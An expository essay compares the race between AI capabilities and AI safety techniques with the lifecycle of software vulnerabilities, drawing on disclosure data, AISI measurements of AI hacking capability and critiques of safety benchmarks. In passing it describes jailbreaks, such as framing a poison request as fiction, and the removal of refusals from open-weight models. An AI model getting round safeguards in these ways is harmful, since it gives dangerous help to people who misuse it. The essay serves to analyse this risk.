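# Can AI safety techniques keep pace with AI capabilities? Evidence from software vulnerabilities

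## The question and the life of a software vulnerability

AI safety techniques are methods for keeping an artificial intelligence system's behaviour within bounds. Developers train a system to refuse dangerous requests, put filters around it and monitor what it does. AI capabilities are the things a system can do, such as writing software or planning an experiment. Capabilities have grown quickly for several years. The question is whether safety techniques can improve at least as quickly, or whether each generation will be harder to contain than the one before.

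Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, gave an early form of the question in 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an OpenAI essay about AI systems generally smarter than humans, Altman wrote that "it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases". Taken literally, this asks for more than keeping pace, since the ratio would stay constant if both advanced at the same rate. Altman named no unit for either quantity, so the essay provides no way to check whether the ratio has risen. Altman also called it a false dichotomy to talk about safety and capabilities separately, because OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If stronger models do help safety research, growth in capabilities raises both halves of the ratio, and Altman gave no argument in the essay that the safety half will rise faster.

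Computer security has seen a comparable contest for decades. Attackers look for flaws in software, defenders look for the same flaws to repair them, and a better tool for finding flaws helps both. CSO's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) describes this as an arms race in which AI flaw-finding helps defenders more, because repairing a flaw permanently denies it to attackers. It acknowledges that attackers can still exploit the flaw until customers install the repair. Security is a useful guide mostly because people recorded the dates. For many thousands of flaws, there is some public record of when they became known, and for a smaller number, there is a record of when a repair came out or an attack began. Records of attacks on AI safeguards go back only a few years.

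### One flaw from start to finish

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do what its owner forbids. Suppose a team of volunteers maintains Larkzip, an invented piece of free software that opens compressed files, and hospital mail servers use it to look inside attachments.

| Stage | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 14 March 2022 | The team releases a version that does not check the length of file names |
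| Discovered | 3 February 2026 | A researcher notices that an overlong name lets a file take control of the server |
| Reported | 5 February 2026 | The researcher tells the team in private |
| Fixed | 2 April 2026 | The team releases a corrected version |
| Disclosed | 2 May 2026 | The researcher and the team publish the details |
| Attacked | 11 May 2026 | Criminals send booby-trapped files to hospitals |
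| Fix installed | 20 June 2026 | One hospital updates its mail server |

The booby-trapped file is an exploit, a working input or program that uses a vulnerability. The flaw was in the software for almost four years before anyone noticed it. The volunteers then took 56 days to fix it, and the criminals first attacked nine days after its disclosure. The hospital took 79 days to install the fix. Although the fix was free to download, the hospital spent the last 40 of those days exposed to an attack that was already under way.

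Real chains are often longer. The hospital probably bought its mail server from a company, which must build the corrected Larkzip into its own product before the hospital can install the fix. Willis (2025), writing for Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, calls this earlier delay the "upstream patch gap" (a patch is a software update that fixes a flaw). Willis points out that the flaw is fixed for the user only once the update is on the device.

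### Zero-days and N-days

The stages can come in a different order. Suppose criminals had found the Larkzip flaw first and used it on 20 January 2026, two weeks before the researcher noticed it. The flaw would then have been a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix for it exists. In the original story it is an N-day, a vulnerability whose fix or details are public but which many users have not yet patched. The same flaw can be a zero-day in January and an N-day from April onwards.

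Installing fixes faster is enough to defend against an N-day, but a zero-day has no fix to install, so the defender has to find the flaw sooner or limit the damage some other way. The time from the first attack to the fix also differs in sign between the two cases, at plus 72 days in the January story and minus 39 days in the original. Averaging them gives about 16 days, which describes neither case. For this reason, *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) reports the positive and negative intervals separately.

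Disclosure can also come before the fix, for instance if the volunteers do nothing and the researcher loses patience, but this is less common. In *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), the fix came first for 268 of 312 vulnerabilities (about 86%) and disclosure came first for 19 (about 6%). *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) followed 593 vulnerabilities in Maven, a large public store of components for the Java programming language, and found that 106 (18%) were public before users had a corrected release to adopt. The two studies dated disclosure by different events, so the higher figure in the second is not evidence of a worsening trend. The Maven study also describes silent fixes, where the maintainers correct the flaw without mentioning security. Users are then protected only if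 they happen to update routinely.

### The lifecycle model of 2000

The practice of dating the stages of a vulnerability's life goes back to *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000). Its model has seven states, birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death, which differ somewhat from the seven stages above. "Disclosure" includes telling the vendor privately, while "publicity" is when knowledge of the vulnerability spreads widely. "Scripting" is when someone packages the attack so that people with little skill can run it. A vulnerability dies when the number of systems it can still harm becomes insignificant, whether because administrators have patched or retired them or because attackers have lost interest. Only the first three states have a fixed order.

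The three researchers tested the model on incident reports from 1996 to 1999 from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a clearing house for security incidents at Carnegie Mellon University. They took the three vulnerabilities with the most incidents and counted an intrusion only where the evidence clearly showed that the attacker had broken in through that flaw. The first was in phf, a directory-lookup program that came with popular web servers. Jennifer Myers published the flaw on 5 February 1996, and advisories explaining how to correct it followed within weeks. A scripted attack appeared in June. Intrusions began to climb steeply in August and continued until November 1998. The second case combined two flaws in mail-server software and followed much the same pattern. The third was a flaw in the software that translates internet names into addresses. Successful attacks on it stopped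 after about six months, which the researchers still thought far too long for a known and corrected flaw.

In all three cases a patch was available at least a month before sites reported intrusions. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that scripting, more than disclosure, sets off widespread attacks, and that existing patches could have prevented nearly all the reported intrusions. The evidence for these conclusions is limited because victims chose whether to report, many presumably did not, and the three most-attacked flaws of the late 1990s may not resemble the typical one. Still, the cases show that attacks can continue for years after a fix exists, so the number of fixes alone is a poor measure of how safe users are.

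### Telling the owner first

The 30 days between fix and disclosure in the Larkzip story come from a convention called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's owner first and publishes only after a fixed period. CERT/CC has coordinated such exchanges since 1988. According to its *CERT Guide to CVD*, the reason for waiting is that knowledge of a flaw can help adversaries when the people running the software have no way to remedy it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier research in which both disclosure and the release of a patch made attacks more frequent in the short run. A patch can help attackers because they can compare the old version with the new and see what changed.

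The argument for publishing anyway is that capable attackers may already know of the flaw while the people who run the software do not. A deadline also pressures the vendor to act. Under the "90+30" rule that Google Project Zero has used since 2021, the vendor has 90 days to fix the flaw. If it does so in time, users get another 30 days to install the update before the team publishes the technical details. Since July 2025, the team has also announced the affected product and the deadline within about a week of each report, without technical details. One entry in its *Reporting Transparency* records a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

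AI has put the convention under strain. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports the security researcher Himanshu Anand's view that the assumptions behind the 90 days have failed, starting with the assumption that whoever found a flaw is probably the only one who has. Stanley (2026), a maintainer who handles reports for large open-source projects under a 90-day maximum, described processes "bursting at the seams" in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any flaw reported after research with a large language model, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. Tarreau (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes a message from Jacob Bachmeyer agreeing that people should regard these flaws as already public. If rediscovery is common and fast, the private period mostly protects attackers.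 These accounts carry weight as the impressions of people who deal with the reports, but they do not measure how often two parties find the same flaw.

### The public records

When the details of the Larkzip flaw come out, the flaw also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, the public, numbered entry for a disclosed vulnerability. The scheme began in 1999 because every security tool had its own names for flaws, which made comparing their output laborious. According to the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024), the program produced 321 records in its first year, each with a number, a short description and a reference. One non-profit, MITRE, then assigned all the numbers. Since 2016 the program has handed most of that work to software vendors, open-source projects and other organisations, 408 in all by September 2024. Yearly output rose from 6,457 records in 2016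 to 28,961 in 2023. Some of that rise surely reflects the larger number of organisations able to issue records, so the yearly count is a poor measure of how many flaws software contains.

A CVE record need not mean that anyone has attacked the flaw. For that there is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a listing:

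- the vulnerability has a CVE number;
- there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it on a real system without the owner's permission;
- there is a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor.

Failed attempts count as exploitation, including attacks on a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract intruders. Scanning for vulnerable machines and publishing a demonstration of an exploit do not count. Published demonstrations are a poor guide to exploitation because many flaws with public exploit code are never used in an attack. Many attacks also use unpublished code. The catalogue has legal force for US federal civilian agencies. A June directive from CISA (2026) ranks flaws partly by their KEV status, and *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) reports a three-day patching deadline for the most dangerous cases.

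Such records capture only part of a vulnerability's life. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy gathered open data on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date disclosure for 98% of them, a fix for 15.7% and discovery for under 10%. They could not find the date on which someone told the vendor for any of them. Most of their exploitation dates are the days on which a catalogue listed the flaw, sometimes years after attacks began. CISA's catalogue, for example, took in 287 entries on its first day in November 2021. Many records name the corrected version without saying when it came out, so a vulnerability with no fix date may still have been fixed. The records are far better than anything that exists for AI safeguards, but their dates often show when an event was recorded rather than when it happened.

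### Safeguards, jailbreaks and the proposed parallel

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some safety techniques, such as monitoring an AI agent while it works, address what the model does of its own accord. Others, called safeguards, are meant to stop people from misusing the model. One safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Another is a filter, a separate program that reads the requests or the answers and blocks the dangerous ones.

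A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past these safeguards. A model might refuse a plain request for a poison recipe but supply the recipe when the user presents the request as a scene in a novel. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so it is far more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak that works for only one.

With most commercial models, users send requests to the developer's computers, where the developer can add filters and watch for abuse. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. Whoever runs it can leave out the filters and train the model to stop refusing requests. The CSO essay predicts that AI companies' monitoring will matter less as more people run powerful models on their own machines.

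The proposed parallel matches the stages like this:

| Stage | Software | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | A release contains a flaw | The developer releases a model whose safeguards have a gap |
| Discovered | A researcher finds the flaw | A tester finds a jailbreak |
| Reported | The researcher tells the software's owner | The tester tells the model's developer |
| Fixed | The owner writes a patch | The developer retrains the model or updates a filter |
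| Disclosed | A CVE record and technical details appear | The tester or the developer publishes the method |
| Attacked | Someone uses an exploit on a real system | Someone uses the jailbreak to get harmful help |
| Fix installed | Each user updates | The developer updates its own servers; people running an open-weight model must replace their copies |

Whether retraining repairs a model the way a patch repairs software is contested. If the parallel holds even roughly, the Larkzip dates have counterparts in AI. A developer that learns of a jailbreak on 5 February and updates its filter on 2 April takes 56 days to fix it. Every customer of its hosted model gets the fix that same day, but anyone who downloaded an open-weight model in January still has the January version.

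## Ways to measure whether defence keeps pace

The dates in a history like Larkzip's show how fast a defence moves. Whether that is fast enough depends on what one means by keeping pace. The phrase has at least three meanings, which can give different answers about the same events:

- Bounded harm: the damage from attacks stays below a set level.
- Matched growth: some measure of defence grows at least as fast as some measure of capability.
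- Defence first: each defence is in place before the matching capability is widely available.

A hypothetical group of hospitals can cope with up to 25 break-ins a year. Attacks on them double every year, and their defences always stop 99% of those attacks.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks attempted | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Attacks stopped | 990 | 1,980 | 3,960 |
| Break-ins | 10 | 20 | 40 |

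Matched growth holds, because the number of attacks stopped also doubles every year. Defence first holds too if the hospitals installed each year's new filters before criminals had that year's new tools. Bounded harm still fails in the third year, because the defences let through a constant 1% of a growing number of attacks. To stay at 10 break-ins a year, the hospitals would have to halve that share every year. Bounded harm can also hold when the defences have not improved at all. For example, break-ins may stay at 10 a year if criminals lose interest in hospitals because banks pay better.

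The bounded-harm measure is closest to what people care about, but its evidence comes after the damage, and a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. The matched-growth measure can give earlier warning, though its result depends heavily on the units used. The defence-first measure requires only two dates and a decision about what counts as widely available.

One reasonable deadline for defenders is the release of an open-weight model with the capability in question. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks, and as one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. By that comparison, open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind. AISI had earlier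 estimated a gap of 6 to 10 months from internal tests. In the invented Larkzip example, the fix reached the hospital's server 135 days after the first report, which would miss a four-month deadline but meet a seven-month one.

Scholars of international relations have a similar problem defining the "offense-defense balance", their term for the relative ease of attack and defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists uses of the term that refer to spending, damage, stability and difficulty. It concludes that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That seems right for choosing a research project, but someone deciding whether to release a stronger model needs to know how far behind defence is, and has to choose a definition to measure that.

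### The arithmetic of backlogs

A backlog is the number of reported flaws not yet fixed. It changes in a simple way:

backlog at the end of the month = backlog at the start + reports arriving − reports fixed

When arrivals and fixes balance over a long period, the backlog settles at a steady level, which depends on two numbers:

average backlog = arrival rate × mean time to fix

The average number of open reports equals the rate at which reports arrive multiplied by the average time to fix one, a relation known as Little's law. If 1,000 reports arrive each month and maintainers take three months on average to fix one, an average of 3,000 are open at any time.

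Suppose an AI tool then raises arrivals to 4,000 reports a month, while the maintainers can still fix only 1,000. The backlog grows by 3,000 a month, from 3,000 at the start to 39,000 after a year. If the maintainers work in order of arrival, a report arriving then will wait 39 months. Little's law no longer gives a steady backlog, because the backlog keeps growing. The maintainers still release 1,000 fixes a month, so a chart of fixes released stays flat and doesn't show the problem.

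Extra staff would solve only part of the problem, because users' exposure grows with the number of reports if the time to fix stays constant. If the maintainers quadruple their capacity but still take three months over each report, the backlog settles at 12,000. Fixes have grown as fast as reports, so matched growth holds, but users face four times as many known, unfixed flaws. To return the backlog to 3,000, the maintainers would have to cut the mean time to fix to about 23 days.

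A count of open reports is still only a rough guide to danger. Some reports are duplicates or mistakes, and fifty severe flaws can matter more than thousands of trivial ones. The danger also depends on whether attackers have found the reported flaws too.

### Flaws that nobody has fixed yet

Maintainers who can fix only a quarter of the vulnerabilities reported to them have to choose which ones. They might fix the easy ones promptly and leave the rest.

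| | Before the AI tool | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports arriving in one month | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Of these, fixed within a year | 950 | 1,000 |
| Share fixed within a year | 95% | 25% |
| Median time to fix, among those fixed | 60 days | 60 days |

The median time to fix has not changed, although most reports now go unanswered, because it covers only the reports that were fixed and leaves out the long waits that would have raised it. Statisticians call these unfinished waits censored. If a report has been open for a year, we know only that its time to fix is at least a year. The median for all 4,000 reports cannot be calculated yet, because fewer than half of them have been fixed.

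The usual remedy is to take all the flaws that arrived in a given month and report the share fixed within 30, 90 and 365 days. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to handle patients who are still alive when a study ends, estimates the share fixed after any number of days. Both methods also prevent recent months from looking better than they are. If the data end on 1 December, any flaw that arrived on 1 November and has been fixed took at most 30 days, so the newest fixes always look fast.

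Open records of exploited vulnerabilities are also hard to interpret because a vulnerability with no recorded fix date may still have been fixed. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy leave the interval from exploitation to patch open whenever they have no patch date. Counting all these cases as unfixed would exaggerate the problem, and dropping them would hide it just as badly.

### Means and medians

Delays in security are usually very uneven. Suppose attackers first use five flaws 1, 2, 2, 5 and 445 days after disclosure. The median delay is 2 days and the mean is 91. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy quote the same median and mean from earlier research by Householder and colleagues, who measured the time until someone published exploit code. Of the 75,807 vulnerabilities in that research, 3,164 (about 4%) had public exploit code.

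A few very long times to attack raise the mean but barely change the median, so the two can move in opposite directions. If attackers begin to hit most new flaws on the first day but also exploit a few ten-year-old ones, the median falls and the mean rises. Defenders need the whole distribution. A hospital that takes 79 days to install a fix, for example, needs to know what share of flaws are attacked within 79 days. It also needs to know whether that is a share of all flaws or only of those that are attacked. "Half of attacked flaws are attacked within two days" is far less alarming than "half of all flaws are attacked within two days", and a headline writer can easily turn one into the other.

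### How fast attack capability grows

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take human experts. METR, a non-profit research organisation, has used time horizons to track models' software engineering ability, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, applies the same measure to hacking.

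AISI gives each model a set of self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting weaknesses in a target system, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. From each model's success rates, it estimates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best model available at each date to estimate how long the horizon takes to double.

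In November 2025 the estimated doubling time for the horizon was 8 months. In February 2026 AISI estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both curves. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

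One reason is that the test had too few tasks that were hard enough for these models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI lifted the token limit. Because the two models hardly fail at all, the test can't show how long a task must be before they start to fail, so their measured horizons are at best lower bounds. AISI says it is building harder tests, some with active defenders.

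Independent estimates give some reassurance about the trend before that point. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, recalls an earlier measurement that found a doubling time of about 5 months, with the best models of June 2025 succeeding half the time at 6-minute tasks. Peters notes that each model had one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested ten professional security experts for comparison. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm found a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

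| Estimate | Skill | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Hacking | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 50% | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| METR's data, as AISI analysed them | Software engineering | 80% | 4.2 months since late 2024 |

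The recent estimates mostly fall between 4 and 6 months, which is decent agreement given that they use different tasks and experts. AISI's estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. But the estimates share a method, so they share its weaknesses. Human time is only a rough measure of difficulty, because some things that people do quickly are hard for AI and vice versa. AISI also has few human timings for its longest tasks.

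AISI limits tokens because success rates are otherwise too high to calculate a horizon, and because the limit makes old and new models easier to compare. But the limit also means that the results understate what an attacker could do. AISI reports elsewhere that a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, twenty times as many, cost about $10 on average, which would hardly deter a criminal.

The tasks also contain no defenders. In a separate test, AISI ran a newer version of Mythos Preview on two simulated company networks, starting from inside each one. The model completed one attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. Those networks were undefended too, so the results show growing skill but not how often an attack on a real, monitored network would succeed.

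To test for matched growth, we would ideally measure defence in the same unit as capabilities. The closest candidate is probably the number of expert hours needed to defeat a model's safeguards. Most published measures of AI safety are scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), which have their own problem.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A rising safety score might show only that a model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks covering reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination along which the models differed most. This combination, which they called the capabilities score, captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the same models on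 safety benchmarks and calculated how closely each ranking agreed with the ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse order. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | Intended to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Human oversight of AI on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Moral judgement | 82.2% |
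| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Unbiased decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting misuse | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity part | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −86.0% |

For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could raise its score on those benchmarks by training a bigger model and present the result as progress in safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

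Calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, shows how the mix-up can arise in the mathematics. A popular measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = E[(P − c)²] + E[P(1 − P)]

Here c is the confidence the model states, P is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, and E means the average. A lower score is better. The first part is the calibration error. The second part shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, whatever the calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 95% of the time and always states 95%, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.0475. Among the chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

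A safety property can matter even if it correlates highly with capability. Users are better off if more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties will probably improve with capability, and want safety researchers to work on problems that bigger models will not solve. But a benchmark tied to capability is a poor measure of whether safety research keeps pace, because its scores will rise with capability whatever safety researchers do. The negative correlations also need careful interpretation. WMDP treats hazardous knowledge as unsafe, so a model that knows more is almost bound to score worse. The jailbreak result reflects how developers trained 26 models up to 2024, and is too weak to show that capability itself makes models easier to jailbreak.

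Later work has qualified the earlier findings. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. However, it measured capability with a leaderboard based on users' votes, and Ren and colleagues had counted an earlier version of that leaderboard as an alignment benchmark. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found the opposite risk. Of 40 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, 24 measure safety without measuring usefulness, so a model that is too weak to complete a harmful task can appear safe.

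A safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on the scoring rule. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, in which a model reads records of agents' actions and says which were unsafe. A score that gave equal weight to spotting unsafe records and clearing harmless ones had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard test of knowledge. When the score counted only the harmless records that a model correctly cleared, the correlation was 0.16. On R-Judge's headline score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models. Wang and colleagues also report that at first, with seven models, they saw an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks (a correlation of −0.64), but it vanished with 18 models (0.02).

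Safety may not be a single quantity that these benchmarks can measure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that describing the results required three separate abilities. One ability accounted for 47% of the variation, and all three together accounted for 77%. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. One score from BBQ, a widely used test of bias, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

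There is no general safety curve to compare with the time horizon curve, and no agreed way to measure the safety progress in Altman's ratio of safety progress to capability progress. Someone who claims that safety is keeping pace has to name a specific property, such as resistance to a certain kind of jailbreak, and show that scores on it don't rise simply because models get smarter.

### When both sides invest more

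Even with perfect measures, equal growth need not leave attackers and defenders where they were. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled attackers and defenders who search the same software for flaws. The attacker gets a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. Let N be the number of flaws, and let A and D be the numbers that the attacker and the defender can expect to find with the effort they put in. If neither A nor D exceeds N, then

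expected zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

That is the attacker's finds multiplied by the share of flaws the defender missed. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, it gives:

| Flaws each side finds | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected zero-days | 9 | 18.75 | 25 | 18.75 | 9 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both put little effort into searching for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so nearly everything the attacker finds is a zero-day, and more effort on both sides produces more zero-days. Once both have covered more than half of the software, the attacker's additional finds are mostly flaws the defender already knows, and the number of zero-days falls. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Better search tools have the same effect as more effort, so AI that helps both sides equally could increase zero-days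 for years before reducing them.

The model assumes that the two sides discover flaws independently, that nobody introduces new flaws during the search, and that the number of flaws found grows in proportion to effort until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern holds when they allow for overlapping discoveries or diminishing returns. The assumption that no new flaws appear matters more. They say that defence is favoured in the long run if defenders can find large majorities of the flaws faster than new ones appear. If programmers add flaws faster than that, defenders never reach the right-hand side of the table.

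Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the defender benefits when attacker and defender discover more of the same flaws. In the extreme case where both sides find flaws in exactly the same order, equal effort leaves the attacker with nothing to exploit. Yet the maintainers who worry about coordinated disclosure see common rediscovery as a danger. The two views are compatible because, in the model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, overlap helps the defender only if repair is quick. If the defender needs 56 days to write a fix and users need another 79 to install it, an attacker who finds the same flaw has months to use it.

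The later swing towards defence also requires that the defender can cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast this with ships defending against missiles, where each interceptor may miss, so no number of interceptors guarantees full coverage. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and stops 90% of them, 10 out of 100 missiles get through, and 100 out of 1,000. Equal growth on both sides then favours the attacker at every level.

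### Faster exploits, faster patches, faster installation

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models the search for flaws separately from the race that follows disclosure. The search model bears directly on whether a defender can ever find every flaw. It gives the rate of discovery in week t as C × t^(−α), where C is the initial rate and α determines how quickly the rate falls. The total number of flaws found levels off if α is above 1 but grows without limit if α is below 1.

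Lohn and Jackson took α to be about 3 for fuzzing, a simple automated method that feeds a program masses of random input and watches for crashes, and about 0.4 for a crowd of people hunting for rewards. With their values of C, the fuzzer's total levels off at around 43 flaws after the first week, while the crowd's reaches about 97 in the first year and over 400 in ten years. They concluded that faster tools help defenders, because developers can find everything the tools can find before release, and that more creative tools may do harm by turning up flaws indefinitely. The second conclusion is weaker if attackers will have the creative tools anyway. Lohn and Jackson also acknowledge that real software cannot contain infinitely many flaws. Data is needed to determine whether searching measurably depletes the supply.

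Their model of the race has three delays, which they fitted to earlier studies:

- Writing the patch: 78% of flaws have one by the day of disclosure. For the rest, the fitted curve gives a median of about 10 days, with a long tail.
- Installing it: half of the machines have the patch after about 100 days.
- Writing an exploit: about half of the flaws have one after 50 days.

A machine is exposed when an exploit exists and the machine is still unpatched, so the exposed share is the product of those two probabilities. For flaws disclosed before a patch exists, exposure peaks at 41% on day 55, and 8.5% of machines remain exposed after a year. One can then speed up one delay at a time. Their equations and parameters give roughly these results for day 100:

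| Change | Machines exposed on day 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Patches written instantly | 31% |
| Installation five times faster | 10% |
| Exploits written instantly | 60% |
| Exploits and patches both written instantly | 50% |
| Exploits written instantly, installation five times faster | 15% |

Instant patch writing barely helps, because the patch then waits months for someone to install it. If AI makes exploits and patches equally fast to write, defenders end up worse off than before, even though the two technologies have kept perfect pace with each other. Faster installation more than makes up for instant exploits. (The policy brief that accompanies the model, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), describes the effect of faster installation on day 100 as a decrease of "400 percent". That can't be literal, and the equations give a fall to about a quarter of the original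 level.)

Lohn and Jackson warn against reading these numbers as precise projections. They treat the three delays as independent, although a flaw that is easy to exploit may also be easy to patch. The data on installation delay did not fully separate it from the time spent writing patches. The table also covers only the 22% of flaws that lack a patch at disclosure. The other 78% already have one, so writing patches faster after disclosure would not help with them, which strengthens the case for faster installation. That case seems robust, since it depends only on installation being much slower than patch writing.

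### The parameters that decide the outcome

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) condenses the contest into one number, the arms race ratio. If q is the level of insecurity, a the attacker's investment in AI and d the defender's, then

R = (∂q/∂a) / (−∂q/∂d)

R is the insecurity that one more unit of attack investment adds, divided by the insecurity that one more unit of defence investment removes. When R is below 1, an extra unit of investment helps the defender more than the attacker. R can change as the two sides invest, so a value below 1 today does not guarantee that the defender will win later.

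A favourable R also doesn't help defenders who don't invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this objection to Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, in which the shift towards defence depends on companies spending the money. Many small organisations may never reach the level at which more investment on both sides starts to help them.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender that divides its spending between finding weaknesses in advance and responding quickly to break-ins. When attacks were very cheap, the best plan put all the extra money into response. Compared with a plan that could improve only how well the defender found weaknesses, it cut the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 units and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. When attacks cost twice as much, the best plan invested in both. This suggests moving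 money towards response if AI makes attacks cheaper, though the figures come from chosen parameters and not from real organisations.

Taken together, the models turn on a short list of quantities, most of which one could in principle measure:

| Parameter | What helps the defender |
|---|---|
| Flaws left to find | Few, with new ones appearing more slowly than defenders find them |
| Overlap between the two sides' discoveries | High, if fixes reach users quickly |
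| Defenders' investment | Enough to cover most of the software |
| Time to write an exploit | Long |
| Time to install a fix | Short |
| Attacker's cost per attempt | High |

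## What public records show about the speed of finding, fixing and attacking

Researchers timed several of these delays long before language models could find flaws, and their figures give a baseline for judging what has changed.

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) summarises Frei's study of flaws disclosed from 2000 to 2007, which combined public vulnerability data with three archives of exploits. Of the flaws that eventually had a known exploit, 15% had one by the day of disclosure. Of the flaws that eventually had a patch, 43% had one by that day. These percentages cover different sets of flaws, so the difference between them means little. Within 30 days of disclosure, 94% of the exploits had appeared, while some Microsoft and Apple flaws still had no patch after 180 days. Frei and colleagues later measured the gap between exploit and patch on about 27,000 flaws. The archives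 contain demonstrations that attackers do not always use, so this work measured when exploits became available, not when attacks happened.

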